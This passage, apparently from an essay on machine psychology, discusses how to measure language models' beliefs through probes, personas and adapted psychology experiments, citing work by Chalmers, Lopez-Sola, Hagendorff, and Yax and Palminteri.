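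A model's internal activity can partly replace reaction times as a measure, because it may show a conflict that doesn't appear in the final answer. Researchers usually read this activity with a probe, which has the same weaknesses here as in the studies of models' errors. It may detect hard questions instead of mistakes, or find information that the model never uses. A probe is also an instrument that the researcher has added, whereas a student's delay is part of the student's own behaviour. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers changed the activity and found that the answer changed too.

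All three methods are mainly available for models with public parameters. Most of the strongest models do not have public parameters, so outside researchers can often study only the models' answers.

### Who is doing the believing?

Two statements show a contradiction in belief only if the same believer holds both. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* mentions three candidates for the believer from recent work, including papers by David Chalmers (2025) and by Beckmann and Butlin (2026): the trained network, a single conversation (the network together with its context), or the persona the model is expressing.

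The choice can turn a contradiction into an ordinary disagreement. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models short instructions such as "You are a philosopher" and "You are a tax accountant", and the philosopher instruction moved the models' answers towards the view that reality is spiritual. Suppose a model gives both answers, "Reality is spiritual" and "Reality is purely physical", in one of three situations.

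| Who believes | A philosopher and an accountant, in separate conversations | Two philosophers, in separate conversations | One philosopher, in a single conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| The persona | Disagreement | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| The conversation | Disagreement | Disagreement | Contradiction |

The philosopher in the last column may also have changed its mind between the two answers, in which case nobody has contradicted anybody.

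The right candidate depends on the claim. Separate storage is a claim about the network, because only the parameters last from one conversation to the next. For example, Gaber and colleagues' model learned an invented fact in English and still got it wrong in Arabic, which raises the question of what the network had stored. For the claim that a belief guides action, the conversation is a better choice, because the reasoning and the action take place there.

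Giving Lopez-Sola and colleagues' models four different identities hardly changed their answers about whether the world is good or safe, and repeated runs varied little. The identities had larger effects on a broader survey that included questions about morality, authority and human nature. A tax accountant persona who helps clients evade taxes changed more answers than an honest one did. Treating personas such as the philosopher and the accountant as separate believers is therefore of little use for explaining answers about the safety of the world, but it may help with moral questions.

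Researchers should make this choice before they see the answers. Otherwise, they can explain away any contradiction by attributing the conflicting answers to different believers. Even if each conversation counts as a separate believer, the thousand answers about the fire would come from a thousand believers with exactly the same training, so they would still be poor evidence about other models.

Chalmers has also proposed the term "quasi-belief" for a state that explains and predicts behaviour as a belief would, whether or not it is a genuine belief. Lopez-Sola and colleagues say that their use of "belief" can be read this way. The term lets researchers study a model without first settling whether it has genuine beliefs, but they still have to decide whose quasi-beliefs they are counting.

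### The defence of machine psychology

Thilo Hagendorff and his colleagues proposed a field of the same name in *Machine Psychology* (2023; later version in *Science Advances*, 2026). They argue that language models now behave in such complex and novel ways that researchers should study them as participants in psychology experiments. Benchmarks mostly measure how many answers a model gets right. An experiment changes one thing at a time, so it can also show what the answers depend on and reveal abilities that benchmarks miss.

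Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, write that psychologists developed behavioural methods to study minds whose physical workings they couldn't observe directly. These methods don't depend on what the subject is made of. Language models are also hard to observe, because they are enormous and their developers rarely disclose how they trained them.

Hagendorff and his colleagues recognise that a careless experiment can mislead, so they recommend rewriting published tests so that a model can't repeat a memorised answer, using many varied prompts, shuffling the answer options, and adding control conditions. For the fire story, this would mean new stories with new causes, several wordings of each, and versions that never mention the false cause. If the retracted cause still affected the answers, the researcher would have learned something about how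 the model behaves.

This is a good defence of the experiments. The safeguards deal with much of the contamination and wording problems, and testing many prompts makes researchers less likely to treat a thousand runs of one prompt as a thousand separate observations. These methods don't establish measurement invariance, but a finding about a model's behaviour doesn't always need it. Lin, who is more critical of the field, also thinks that the evidence required should depend on the claim. Describing a model's behaviour requires the least evidence, claiming that it simulates people requires more, and claiming that it works as people do requires the most.

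An adapted test can also be useful without measuring a human trait. Lin cites Ma and colleagues (2025), who used a version of the IAT to measure models' attitudes to neutral words. The scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models later wrote. Both measures concern a model's choice of words, so the close match is less impressive than a correct prediction of its hiring decisions would be. But the test evidently measured something that affected what the models did.

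Yax and Palminteri suggest that before researchers choose a task for a model, they should consider its *umwelt*, the biologists' word for the world as a particular creature perceives it. A model with the whole story of the fire in its context is in a very different position from a person trying to remember it. To make the tasks more alike, researchers could train a model on the claim about the paint and later on the correction, then ask about the fire in a new conversation. The model would have to answer from what it had stored, as the people did.
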